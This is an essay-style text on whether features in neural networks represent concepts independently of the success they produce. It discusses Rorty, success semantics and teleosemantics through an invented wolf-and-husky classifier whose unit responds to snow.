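# Whether features inside neural networks can represent concepts independently of the success they bring

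## What it means for a learned feature to represent a concept

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a computer sets by working through examples. Such networks can classify photographs and write text without a programmer specifying the steps. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out those steps afterwards. They often report that part of a network "represents" something, such as a unit in an image classifier that represents snow, or a pattern in a language model that represents whether a noun is singular or plural. They usually use such reports to explain the network's success, on the view that it gives the right answer because something inside it correctly represents the relevant fact.

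The philosopher Richard Rorty argued that we cannot test whether a representation is accurate except by the success that its accuracy is supposed to explain. If that holds for networks, saying that a network gets the answers right because it represents the facts accurately only repeats that it gets the answers right. Whether it holds depends a good deal on what people mean by "feature", "represent", "success" and "independent", and people use all four words loosely.

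### How training produces features

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, sets out the simplest common design. Units stand in layers, and each unit receives the outputs a₁, a₂, … of all the units in the layer before it. It multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function g:

activation = g(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

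One common choice of g turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The activation is the number g outputs for a given input, and researchers use the same word for the list of numbers a whole layer produces. A photograph goes in as a list of pixel values, each layer turns one list into another, and the last layer gives a score to each possible answer.

Training sets a network's weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, and the backpropagation algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would change that loss. The computer then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over many examples. Language models learn in much the same way, typically with the next piece of a text as the correct output.

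No one specifies during training that a middle layer should respond to snow. According to *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability*, any features a network learns are there because they help with computations that reduce the loss. Since success on the training examples produced the feature, it is reasonable to suspect that what the feature represents is related to success. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare networks to things that people grow rather than build. A researcher can read every weight, rerun the network with any activation altered, and still not know how it does its task.

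One could look for a representation of snow in a single unit or in a combination of units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some units in image classifiers respond to one recognisable property, such as a curve, but that such units seem rare in large language models, where many units respond to several unrelated things. They therefore look for directions. If a layer has 500 units, its activations on one input fix a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a particular weighted combination of the 500 numbers. In some systems that turn words into lists of numbers, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen", as if one direction carried gender. A layer can hold more such directions than it has units, provided that the directions are nearly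 at right angles and few are active at once.

Elhage and colleagues concede that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word used for single neurons, directions and components of larger circuits, and identifies only one thing they share, which is that they are all internal items a researcher can change. Here, a feature is a unit, direction or pattern of activations in a trained network that is a candidate for representing something, whether or not it does.

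### The feature and its content

A second and more important confusion is that "feature" can mean either a part of a network or the thing that part represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages in which well-known interpretability papers describe features as parts of a network, connected by weights, and other passages in the same papers where the features are things outside the network, such as dog heads, whiskers and the colour red. Philosophers call the item that does the representing the "vehicle" and what it is about the "content". On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the terrain is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends this distinction to interpretability researchers, because finding the part of a network that carries some content is a different task from working out what that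 content is.

A feature is always an item inside the network, so snow is never a feature. Snow may be a feature's content. It may also be a concept, in the sense of the property or category that a researcher labels the feature as standing for. Labeling a unit doesn't change anything in the network, so a researcher can wrongly label a unit "wolf" when its content, if it has any, is snow.

Machine learning uses "representation" loosely, for any intermediate activation. Harding calls this a "thinner" sense of the word in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. This usage is fine, but it makes "this network contains representations" true of every network, even one that has learned nothing. For philosophers of mind, a representation must be a state that stands for something and can therefore be wrong about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the condition as "To be able to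 represent, you must be able to misrepresent."

Harding uses a made-up case to show why interpretability needs the stronger sense. BERT, a language model, is judging whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion may be false, but it is a candidate explanation only if BERT has an internal state that stands for a word's part of speech and could stand for the wrong one on this sentence. Harding therefore proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property.

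Correlation alone cannot explain how a feature could misrepresent something. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, show why with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and occasionally when the person sees a horse in bad light. If the state's content is whatever causes it, then its content is "dog or badly lit horse", and the state is correct even when the person is looking at a horse. Intuitively, though, the state means "dog" and the horse caused a mistake. Any apparent error can be added to the content in this way, so the state could never be wrong. A theory of content therefore needs a way to distinguish the causes that determine a state's content from those that are accidental.

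*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves error out of the criteria for representation, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. That may well be right as advice on how to diagnose a representation, but it does not help with Rorty's challenge, which concerns accuracy. If a state could never be inaccurate, there would be nothing to test.

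### Wolves, huskies and snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) illustrates the problem with a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken machine learning courses then saw ten of its answers, eight of them correct. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw which parts of each picture drove the answer, 25 mentioned snow or the background, and only three still trusted the classifier.

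In a simplified, invented example, a network sorts 1,000 photographs into wolves and huskies. Most of the wolves stand on snow and most of the huskies on grass. One of the network's units, h, is on exactly when the picture contains snow, and the network answers "wolf" exactly when h is on. A second set of 1,000 photographs contains 250 of each combination of animal and background.

| Photograph | First set | Even set | Unit h | Network's answer |
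|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 475 | 250 | on | "wolf" (right) |
| Wolf on grass | 25 | 250 | off | "husky" (wrong) |
| Husky on grass | 475 | 250 | off | "husky" (right) |
| Husky on snow | 25 | 250 | on | "wolf" (wrong) |

Task success is how well the network's outputs meet the standard of the task. Here it is the share of animals the network names correctly, which is 95% (950 of 1,000) on the first set.

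Accuracy is a different quantity, and it can be measured only once the feature has been assigned a content. A feature is accurate on an input when what it indicates, under that content, matches how things are. Suppose that h means "wolf". Then h is accurate when it is on for a wolf or off for a husky, which is true of 950 photographs, so its accuracy is also 95%. The two figures match because the network answers "wolf" exactly when h is on, so h is accurate on exactly the photographs the network gets right. This would hold for any set of wolf and husky photographs. Explaining the network's 95% by h's accuracy about wolves is therefore circular.

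Suppose instead that h means "snow". Then h is accurate on all 1,000 photographs. The 50 wrong answers are now the fault of the rest of the network, which treats snow as a sure sign of a wolf, whereas on the "wolf" reading h itself misrepresented the animal 50 times.

On the even set, the network gets only the 250 wolves on snow and the 250 huskies on grass right. Task success therefore falls to 50%, which is chance level, and accuracy about wolves necessarily falls with it. Accuracy about snow stays at 100%. If p is the share of photographs in which the animal stands on its usual background, task success and accuracy about wolves both equal p, while accuracy about snow does not depend on p.

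Researchers routinely change the mix in this way. They made Waterbirds, a standard image benchmark, by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training images have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land, whereas in the test images each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026), which still uses the collection, counts 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water in the training images, and 2,255 on each background in the test images.

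### Three things that can succeed

So far "success" has meant the network's success at its task. Interpretability papers report two other kinds, and it is easy to confuse them.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a labelled property from a network's activations. When it predicts well on new inputs, the success is the probe's rather than the network's. Suppose that, on one set of inputs, a probe reading a unit h could predict snow correctly every time and "wolf" correctly 95% of the time. A researcher who counted anything above 90% as good would accept both labels for h. A probe can also do well when the network doesn't use the information. If another unit tracked the time of day perfectly but had a weight of zero on every outgoing connection, a probe could read the hour from it, but removing the unit would not change the network's answers.

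In an intervention, a researcher deliberately changes an activation while the network runs to see how the output changes. The intervention succeeds when the output changes as the researcher predicted. Suppose the link between h and the answer also holds when somebody sets h by hand. Then switching h off in a snowy picture will always change the answer from "wolf" to "husky", as predicted. Switching h off for only the 475 wolves on snow in the first set lowers task success from 95% to 47.5%. Switching it off for only the 25 huskies on snow raises task success from 95% to 97.5%. The prediction holds for every photograph in both cases, so an intervention can succeed whether it makes the network better or worse at the task.

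### Independent of success in what way?

The word "independent" hides at least three questions about h.

One question is whether anyone can find out what h represents without checking how well the network performs. In the invented case, it seems they can at least gather some evidence this way. A person could go through the photographs, note which ones have snow, and compare the notes with h, without ever learning which animals were wolves.

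Another question is what makes "snow" the content of h. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation about cats and not about dogs or cat-shaped things. One family of answers, teleosemantics, appeals to the function that a state acquired through selection or learning. On such a view, past success may be part of what gives h its content, even if people can discover that content without looking at past success. Similarly, a banknote is genuine because the central bank issued it, but a shopkeeper checks the watermark, not the bank's records.

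The remaining question is whether the accuracy of h, once h has a content, is a separate fact from the success it is meant to explain. If the content is "wolf", it is not, because the figures for accuracy and success cannot differ. If the content is "snow", they can differ, and on the even set they do. Accuracy could still be separate from success in this way even if past success fixed the content of h, because success in training is not the same as success on today's photographs. Showing that content depends on a history of success is therefore not enough to show that accuracy and success are the same thing.

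The "snow" reading shows what independence would look like if a network had it. But the example stipulates that label, and the accuracy figures do not show that it is the right one. Reading h as "the network is about to answer 'wolf'" is also 100% accurate on both sets of photographs. The researchers' description of their real classifier, "snow or a light background at the bottom", does at least as well as "snow" on any picture where h is on, and the two readings may agree on every photograph in both sets. A researcher who can choose the content after seeing when h comes on can always find one that fits perfectly, which is Fodor's puzzle again. Something other than the good fit has to make "snow" the right reading before the 100% can count as a discovery about h.

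## Rorty's argument that accuracy has no test apart from success

Richard Rorty (1931–2007) argued against the picture of the mind as a mirror, in which knowing something means having an accurate image of it inside one's head. His most relevant argument for learned features is in the introduction to *Objectivity, Relativism, and Truth* (Rorty, 1991), a collection of his papers, where he calls his position "antirepresentationalism". In *Rorty on realism, antirealism, and antirepresentationalism*, Huetter-Almerigi (2023) describes it as a change of subject, in which Rorty stops asking whether our beliefs match reality and asks whether they help us to act. Rorty was writing about human language and belief, so the implications of his argument for a unit in an image classifier are not obvious.

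### The steps of the argument

People often explain why a way of talking works by saying that it fits the facts. Physicists who talk about atoms make predictions that come true, and the obvious explanation is that there are atoms and that the word "atom" refers to them. Rorty objects that we have "no test distinct from the success which is supposedly explained by this accuracy". Written out as premises, the objection runs roughly like this:

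1. Realists explain the success of some beliefs by saying that those beliefs accurately represent the world.
2. This explanation tells us something new only if we can find out whether the beliefs are accurate without relying on their success.
3. We cannot find that out. Whatever we use to check a belief is another belief or practice, which we trust because it works.
4. Some things are useful without representing anything, so nobody can infer accuracy from success alone.
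5. Explaining success by accuracy therefore tells us nothing new, and we can drop it.

Rorty does not set the argument out in this form, and premise 2 is the one he does least to defend.

Premise 4 rests on comparisons with a fulcrum and a thumb. Moving a fulcrum, the point on which a lever turns, closer to a boulder makes the boulder easier to lift. The weights and distances explain this completely, so there is no need to add that the fulcrum corresponds to the boulder. Similarly, a thumb is useful for gripping branches but isn't about them. The thumb is the more awkward comparison for a realist because evolution shaped it to suit the things our ancestors handled, which shows that something can be fitted to its surroundings over a long history without representing them.

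Rorty also uses a joke from Molière, in which a would-be doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". A dormitive power is just a power to put people to sleep, so the doctor has explained nothing. Rorty thinks that saying atomic physics works because atoms are as they are explains just as little.

These comparisons are not fully consistent with each other. Opium does have a power to put people to sleep, so the doctor's statement is true but empty, whereas "the thumb represents the branch" is false. If "accurate" were only another word for "successful", as the opium comparison suggests, then a useful thumb would be an accurate one. So Rorty must be objecting that realists mean something more than success by "accuracy" and cannot say how to check for the extra part.

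In a passage that Huetter-Almerigi quotes from the same collection, Rorty considers philosophers who explain the success of technology by the existence of elementary particles. He calls this explanation trivial, since it amounts only to saying that we describe our successes as we do because we hold the theories we hold. To satisfy him, a realist would have to describe two parts of a mechanism and show how they interlock. That is hard to do for the relation between physics and the universe, but it may be easier for a network, since researchers can read every weight and change any activation.

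### Checking one belief and checking all of them

Rorty defends premise 3 by claiming that nobody can check all their beliefs at once against something that is not itself a belief. The premise can still seem false, because a carpenter who doubts a tape measure can hold it against a second tape before cutting any wood. Rorty accepts this but would point out that the carpenter is trusting the second tape, and would need a third to check it if they doubted that one too. He draws support for his claim from Hilary Putnam and Donald Davidson, two American philosophers of language.

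Putnam's point concerns reference, the relation between a word and what it stands for. Suppose we want to show that astrophysics succeeds where astrology fails because astrophysicists' words refer to real things. We have to say which things those are, either in the language of astrophysics or in another language that raises the same question. To check our words against the world independently, we would need what Putnam calls a God's-eye standpoint, from which we could see both without using any words of our own, and no one has such a standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* (2001) nevertheless lists Putnam among Rorty's friendly critics who reject the idea that only conversation with other people constrains what we can claim to know.

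Davidson argues against the idea that a language is a scheme for organising raw material, such as sensation, that exists before any language. If that idea were right, we could ask which of two languages organises the material more faithfully. Davidson argues that we can't make sense of the material apart from every language, and that we can't step outside our own language to compare two others. Rorty also takes from Davidson the view that beliefs are states we attribute to people to explain what they do. For example, we might explain why someone walks around a pond by saying she believes the ice is thin. Rorty calls beliefs habits of action, and a habit can serve a person well or badly without representing anything.

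Davidson writes, "Beliefs are true or false, but they represent nothing," a line Rorty quotes in his section of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (1998). Davidson's view therefore gives uncertain support to the claim that we can stop asking whether beliefs get things right once we stop saying that they represent.

According to Smith (2022), in *Antirepresentationalism Before and After Rorty*, Rorty argues that it begs the question to suppose that words are tied to things by a relation independent of all theory and language. He is replying to the hope that science could discover such a relation. He ascribes this hope to David Papineau, who looks to biology, and to David Lewis, who thought that some properties are more natural candidates for our words than others.

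Putnam and Davidson make a good case that we can't check everything at once, but we can check one thing at a time, as the carpenter does. Whether the two tapes agree does not depend on whether the shelf will fit, so comparing them is an independent test when we want to know why this carpenter's shelves fit. A defender of premise 3 has to say that this test doesn't count because the carpenter relies on other beliefs in making the comparison. But then no test of anything would be independent, including the tests that show opium puts people to sleep. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, makes a related point by asking what an observer can learn from watching someone else succeed and fail.

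### How much Rorty is denying

Rorty does believe in a world outside language, though readers have often taken him to deny it. Huetter-Almerigi reports that Rorty accepts that most of the world is as it is whatever we think about it. Rorty also insists that the environment has shaped our language just as it has shaped our bodies, and that our minds could no more be out of touch with reality than our bodies could. But he denies that we explain anything by saying that some of our words or beliefs, unlike others, correspond to the environment.

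Rorty also accepts ordinary scientific questions, such as whether cold fusion, a supposed nuclear reaction at around room temperature, occurred. He objects when a philosopher asks whether it *really* occurred, in some sense that no experiment would bear on. Whether a unit comes on when there is snow in the picture is an ordinary scientific question.

Rorty comes closest to the case of a network in the encyclopedia article on pragmatism. He allows that an earthworm or a thermostat contains representations of its environment "in a weak sense", since each has internal arrangements that are responsible for its reactions to certain stimuli. But he thinks it makes little sense to ask whether the earthworm's representations are accurate. That question does make sense for a stronger notion of representation, which he connects with philosophers who want to know whether the description of the universe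 that best suits human purposes also matches the universe as it is in itself. He rejects their question altogether.

The unit h from the wolf and husky example has representations in the weak sense, because it is responsible for how the network reacts to snowy pictures. So Rorty could let researchers keep the word "representation" if they stopped asking whether h was accurate. For them, that would be a large concession. The weak sense leaves out Ayonrinde and Jaburi's condition that whatever represents must be able to misrepresent.

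But Rorty's two senses seem to leave a gap. Suppose a thermostat reads 20°C in a room where a good thermometer reads 17°C. A heating engineer would say the thermostat is three degrees out, without meaning anything about the universe as it is in itself. Rorty might answer that "three degrees out" only means that the thermostat isn't doing what we want. But the owner may like the room at 17°C, in which case the thermostat would be both inaccurate and satisfactory. We need only this everyday kind of accuracy to ask whether h is right about snow.

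Late in his career, in a 2000 reply to the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg, Rorty accepted that we can get snow right, because the purposes of talking about snow are reasonably clear and there are norms for doing it. He added that we still can't get Reality right, because there are no such norms for talking about that. Huetter-Almerigi thinks this was a substantive revision, since Rorty had earlier held that the world constrains our beliefs only by causing them. Many other Rorty scholars think he was only clarifying what he had always meant. On either reading, a person who looks at a photograph and reports snow can be right or wrong. It doesn't follow that h can be right or wrong, because the norms Rorty has in mind belong to people who use the word "snow" for their own purposes.

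Rorty's argument about testing is easy to confuse with his other arguments, which a network gives us no reason to accept. His best-known target in 1979 was foundationalism, the view that knowledge rests on beliefs that experience gives us directly. He argued that we justify beliefs by giving one another reasons. Someone could agree with all of that and still think that beliefs are accurate or inaccurate. He also held that vocabularies are tools, and that asking which one is best in general is like asking whether a hammer is better than a saw. This bears on whether to label a unit "snow" or "light background", but a label chosen for a purpose may still be part of a good explanation. Both views reflected a moral and political hope that people would answer to each other and stop deferring to any authority beyond themselves, which has no obvious bearing on a unit in a classifier.

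Smith also contrasts Rorty with cognitive scientists who deny that brains work mainly by representing the world. They are trying to give an empirical account of how perception and action work, while Rorty mostly wanted to reform philosophy. An experiment could count against their account, but it's much harder to say what experiment would count against Rorty. That is one reason to build a version of his argument with definite implications for neural networks.

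### The argument applied to a unit in a network

In the wolf and husky example, certain patterns of pixels switch h on, and h makes the network answer "wolf". Those patterns correlate with wolves in the first set of photographs but not in the even set. Training kept h because it lowered the loss, much as evolution kept the thumb. This explains, without using the word "represents", why the network succeeds on the first set and fails on the even set.

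If a researcher then adds that h represents snow, a follower of Rorty can ask what this claim predicts that the causal account did not. If it predicts nothing more, the label is only a short name for a useful part. Researchers can keep using the name for convenience, but it doesn't explain why the part is useful.

The researcher might reply that the causal account has to mention snow as well as patterns of pixels, since those patterns go with wolves only because people photographed the wolves on snow. A follower of Rorty can agree that snow causes light patches in photographs and that these patches switch h on, because Rorty never denied causal contact with the world. The follower needs to reject only the further claim that h is *about* snow, which would imply that it would be a mistake for h to come on for a picture of white sand. On this view, h does with the sand exactly what it does with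 snow, and we call it a mistake only because we were hoping for a snow detector.

This is a better argument about networks than the one in the 1991 introduction, because it doesn't depend on premise 3. Someone could accept that a person can check the photographs for snow without knowing anything about the network's score, and still argue that the content is redundant because the causal facts already explain everything.

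Arguments of this kind can prove too much. We could also describe a brick breaking a window molecule by molecule without mentioning the brick, but few people would conclude that the brick explains nothing. Suppose that h turned on for snow at noon, in blue shadow and under an orange sunset, but stayed off for white sand and white walls. A list of the pixel patterns that turn it on would be very long, and the patterns might have nothing in common except that they came from snow. We could then use the label "snow", but not the list, to predict how h will respond to a new kind of snowy picture. If h instead turns on for anything pale near the bottom of the picture, "pale at the bottom" is a better predictor than "snow". Whether a label is redundant therefore seems to depend on the unit, and nobody can settle it for all networks in advance. Even a label that predicts well would not show that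 h can be mistaken, so a follower of Rorty can still resist that claim.

Bikić and Mukherjee (2024), in *Pragmatist Intelligence*, reach a more sweeping conclusion. They connect machine learning with neopragmatism, the revival of pragmatism associated with Rorty, and say that we should view neural networks "in an anti-representationalist manner". Their main reason is that training will settle on any parameters that fit the target function, the mapping from inputs to outputs the network is supposed to learn, whether or not those parameters resemble anything in the world. They compare networks to pigeons trained to pick out breast cancer in medical images. The pigeons have no concept of illness or diagnosis, but their pecking meets the experimenters' standard, which is all the task requires.

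In another of their examples, a person walking silently through a cemetery seems to be following a rule of reverence, but may only have a sore throat. A rule can describe somebody's behaviour correctly without producing it. The label "comes on for snow" might likewise describe h correctly on every photograph we have while h responds to something else.

Their general conclusion is stronger than their reasons support. They first say that parameters "may or may not" carry information about objects in the world, and that representing is unnecessary for fitting the target. Later they say that networks do not represent knowledge that mirrors reality. But training might produce representations without requiring them, if representing something is a good way to lower the loss, and they do not look inside a network to check. They also discuss parameters, whereas researchers usually look for representations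 in activations. A trained network's weights ordinarily stay the same from one photograph to the next, so a weight can't be right about one and wrong about another, as an activation might be.

Bikić and Mukherjee also take from pragmatism the slogan "if it works, it is true", which is a poor guide to Rorty. The slogan would make accuracy and success the same thing, so accuracy could never explain success. But Rorty (1982) already says in *Consequences of Pragmatism* that we should not expect a philosophically interesting theory of truth. At that time he still made some use of William James's definition of truth as what is good in the way of belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and soon afterwards he gave up all attempts to define truth in other terms. The slogan also conflicts with Bikić and Mukherjee's own example of people who set a clock forward so as not to be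 late, since they call the resulting belief false though useful.

### Whether an explanation needs an independent test

So Rorty can't make accuracy empty by defining it as success, and the argument depends on premise 2. Is it true that an explanation with no independent test tells us nothing?

A single explanation can clearly be good even when we have no test of it apart from what it explains. Suppose footprints on a beach are the only evidence that anybody was there. "Someone walked past" is still a good explanation, and we learn something new from it, such as which way the person went. Rorty could answer that we have seen people make footprints on other occasions, whereas nobody has ever seen a language match the world. That is a fair answer about language as a whole, but it doesn't work for features, because people can look at photographs and units side by side as often as they like.

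The opium joke is also less damaging than it looks. "Dormitive power" is a bad explanation because it repeats what it is supposed to explain, which is a different fault from lacking a separate test. Even so, the doctor has ruled out that the patients fell asleep because it was late. He has placed the cause in the opium, where chemists later found morphine. Similarly, "something in this network tracks snow" could be a first step that researchers later fill in. But "the network names wolves correctly because h is accurate about wolves" does have the fault Molière mocked, since in that example the two percentages can't differ.

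A reviewer of Rorty in The New York Review of Books grants that the world doesn't describe itself and that we can always question the terms in which we describe it. But the reviewer thinks we can still suppose, even without a God's-eye standpoint, that what the world is like "can control the success of our descriptions", meaning that they work or fail because of how things are.

Wilburn (2004), in *The Pragmatic Value of Pragmatic Values*, goes further and argues that Rorty's pragmatism makes sense only against a background of realism about the world. For example, we can say the network is right 95% of the time only if somebody knows which animals are wolves. If an assistant mislabelled the photographs, the 95% is wrong too. So we can't measure success without relying on some accurate beliefs. Rorty could accept this and reply that we settle who is right about the wolves in the usual way,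 by talking to other people who know about wolves. That seems reasonable, but it leaves success no easier to test than accuracy.

Critics call the step from "we can't test it" to "it explains nothing" verificationism, after the doctrine that a statement about the world has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. They say a theory might be badly wrong in a way that nobody could discover, and that this wouldn't make the theory right or the question meaningless. Thomas Nagel, whom Rorty discusses in the 1991 introduction, thinks philosophers should keep trying to climb outside their own minds even if they can't fully succeed.

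Rorty answers that he is not offering a theory of meaning. He says that talk of accurate representation has no useful role in philosophy, not that it is nonsense. He thinks centuries of such talk have led to deadlock and that we should try to lose the habit. In an exchange with Rorty, the philosopher John McDowell argued that whether cold fusion has occurred is a different question from whether one's colleagues will accept that it has. Rorty agreed that the questions differ in meaning, which a strict verificationist could hardly do while also thinking, as Rorty did, that the same evidence settles both. But he said that "the difference is not one that makes a difference", because anything that leads a working scientist to say yes to one will also lead them to say yes to the other.

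This answers the charge, but it turns the conclusion into advice. Rorty holds that there is no best explanation of anything, only the explanation that best suits somebody's purpose. By that standard, we have to ask what purposes people have when they say that a unit represents snow, and whether saying it serves those purposes. We can't tell from representation's poor record in philosophy how useful the idea will be in the study of networks.

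McDowell's two questions also have no close parallel in the case of h. "Is there snow in this photograph?" and "Did the network name the animal correctly?" have different answers for half of the pictures in the even set. Anyone who wanted to know where the classifier would fail before using it on winter photographs of huskies would have a practical reason to care about that difference.

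## Theories that make success part of what a feature represents

Rorty thinks accuracy is so closely tied to success that we should stop talking about accuracy. Other philosophers accept the tie and use it to explain what a representation is about. On their theories, the content of a state depends on what has to be true for the behaviour it produces to succeed. Such a theory would suit neural networks, because a feature could then have content without anyone interpreting it. But the theory might also make it impossible to explain success by accuracy, in which case Rorty would be right about features.

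### Success semantics

In *Success semantics*, Nanay (2012) traces the idea to a 1927 paper by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ramsey considers a chicken whose behaviour towards some caterpillars is useful if, and only if, the caterpillars are poisonous. He suggests that we might call this behaviour a belief that they are poisonous, and that the belief is true when the behaviour is useful. In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended the suggestion to all beliefs. In his version, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action the belief and a desire together cause will satisfy that desire. For example, a thirsty person who believes there is water in a flask will drink from it, and this will quench their thirst if the flask does contain water.

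The unit h in the wolf and husky example has no desires, so it is more like Ramsey's chicken. When h is on, the network answers "wolf", and that answer succeeds if and only if the animal is a wolf, so h means "wolf". But on this reading, h's accuracy and the network's success are the same 95%, so neither can explain the other.

The philosopher Robert Brandom objected to Whyte's theory in *Unsuccessful Semantics* (1994) because the success of an action also depends on the agent's other beliefs, so the truth of one belief guarantees very little. Simon Blackburn makes the same objection, writing that even someone who has got a fact right may have "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head". The usual reply, as Nanay reports it, is to look at many actions at once. The belief that the cookies are in the cupboard combines with different beliefs to produce different actions, and its content is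 what it contributes to the success of all of them. This is like solving simultaneous equations, where one equation with two unknowns has many solutions and a second can narrow them down.

The reply changes the conclusion about h. The invented network has only one task, and two interpretations of h fit it. Either h means "wolf" and the rest of the network passes that on, or h means "snow" and the rest of the network treats snow as a sign of a wolf. If the network also used h to guess the season, "snow" would be the better interpretation because it would explain both uses. So it may be easier to assign a content to a feature with many uses than to one with a single use.

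Brandom also pointed out that an action can fail even when all the agent's beliefs are true. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, gives the example of a drinker who doesn't know their flask has a hole in it. Whyte answered that whenever people act, they also believe that nothing will get in the way. Nanay objects that people often act when they think they have only some chance of succeeding, so they don't need this belief. And if the extra belief is just whichever one would guarantee success, the theory is true by definition. Nanay therefore keeps Ramsey's idea only for the simple states that guide an action directly, but González de Prado Salas argues that unexpected obstacles are a problem for this version too.

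The objection counts against success semantics and supports the view that accuracy is separate from success. If an action based on a true belief can fail because of a hole in a flask, the belief's truth must be something other than the action's success.

### Functions from selection and from training

Teleosemantics deals with obstacles by appealing to the past. It ties a state's content to the functions of whatever produces or responds to that state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. A function here is usually what something was selected for. For instance, we have kidneys because they filtered waste from our ancestors' blood, so filtering is their function. A kidney that fails to filter still has that function, which is why the idea appeals to philosophers who want to explain error.

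Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander are among the best-known defenders of teleosemantics. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau describes monkeys with different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call and look up when they hear the eagle call. Following Millikan, he distinguishes the monkey that produces the call from the "consumers" that respond to it, and he holds that the consumers' behaviour determines what the call means. Running into a tree is a good way to survive a leopard, so the call means that there is a leopard, and it is still true if a monkey slips while running for a tree.

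Artiga gives the standard version of the theory in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*. A state has the content C if its producer has the function of producing it when C holds, and C is the condition that explains why the consumer's past responses to it succeeded. Artiga notes that Neander's account, another theory of this kind, does not mention producers or consumers.

In a network, training can take the place of natural selection. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models* (Williams, 2025) applies the work of the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts learning from feedback among the processes that can set a standard of success for a system's behaviour. Feedback makes some outcomes more likely to recur, and an outcome is successful if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the behaviour. The layers before h are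 the producer and the layers after it are the consumer. The unit that tracked the time of day without affecting the answers would have no such function, however well a probe could read it.

Most new photographs produce a pattern of activations that never occurred in training, so a theory that ties content to past success must explain how such a pattern can represent anything. Teleosemanticists already have an answer, because they face the same problem with honeybees. Artiga explains that the angle of a bee's dance indicates the direction of food and the number of waggles indicates the distance. A bee may perform a dance that no bee has performed before, but selection favoured a general way of matching dances to locations, and the new dance gets its content from that. The same could be true of activations that vary along a direction in a network.

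### The circularity problem

In 1996 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith worried that theories like these make it impossible to explain success by accuracy. Shea developed the worry in *Consumers Need Information* (2007). The argument, which Artiga also sets out in numbered premises, goes roughly like this:

1. The content of a state is the condition that explains why the behaviour it prompts has succeeded.
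2. So a state is accurate when the condition for its behaviour to succeed holds.
3. So "the behaviour succeeded because the state was accurate" means only that the behaviour succeeded because the condition for its success held.
4. This doesn't explain the success.
5. But accurate representations do help to explain success.
6. So the theory of content in step 1 is wrong.

Rorty could accept the first four steps and reject the fifth. Artiga thinks teleosemanticists can't do the same, partly because it would be odd to put so much effort into a theory of content and then say that content explains nothing. He also thinks it very plausible that accuracy helps to explain success. His example is a man who gets a beer because he was right that there was one in the fridge. But Rorty has no theory of content to defend, and he would regard getting the beer as another case of a habit that works.

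Shea, like Rorty, draws the comparison with Molière's dormitive power. He grants that saying an animal succeeded because it had a true representation is somewhat informative, since it rules out luck or help from another animal. But he calls this explanation thin, because it only places one success under a general pattern without showing why true representations lead to success. Millikan replied that it is not as thin as he suggests.

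Teleosemantics defines content by past success, but Shea says this doesn't make its explanation of present success any "more substantial". He seems to be right about h. Suppose that h means "wolf" because of what happened in training. On new photographs, the network still answers "wolf" exactly when h is on, so h's accuracy about wolves and the network's success still can't differ. Defining content by past success helps only if something else can change between training and now, such as what the later layers do with h.

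### Adding a condition about inputs

Shea's solution keeps the success condition and adds another. In his 2007 theory, as Artiga reports it, a state must also carry information about its content, meaning that the content is more likely to hold when the state occurs than when it doesn't. There must be some reason for this correlation, often a causal one, but the correlation need not hold everywhere. For example, the alarm calls of some city birds correlate with cats, while those of the same species in the countryside correlate better with sparrowhawks.

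For h and wolves, the condition is:

P(wolf | h on) > P(wolf | h off)

In the first set of photographs, the figures are 95% and 5%, so h carries information about wolves. In the even set, both are 50%, so h carries none. We can calculate them by comparing h with the photographs, without looking at the network's answers.

The correlation also exists whether or not the network makes good use of it. Suppose that somebody rewires the trained network so that it answers "husky" when h is on and "wolf" when h is off. On the first set, task success falls from 95% to 5%, but 95% of the pictures that turn h on still show wolves. More generally, let *a* be the share of photographs on which h is accurate about wolves. Suppose that the later layers follow h on a share *u* of the photographs, chosen at random, and give the opposite answer on the others. Then:

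task success = au + (1 − a)(1 − u)

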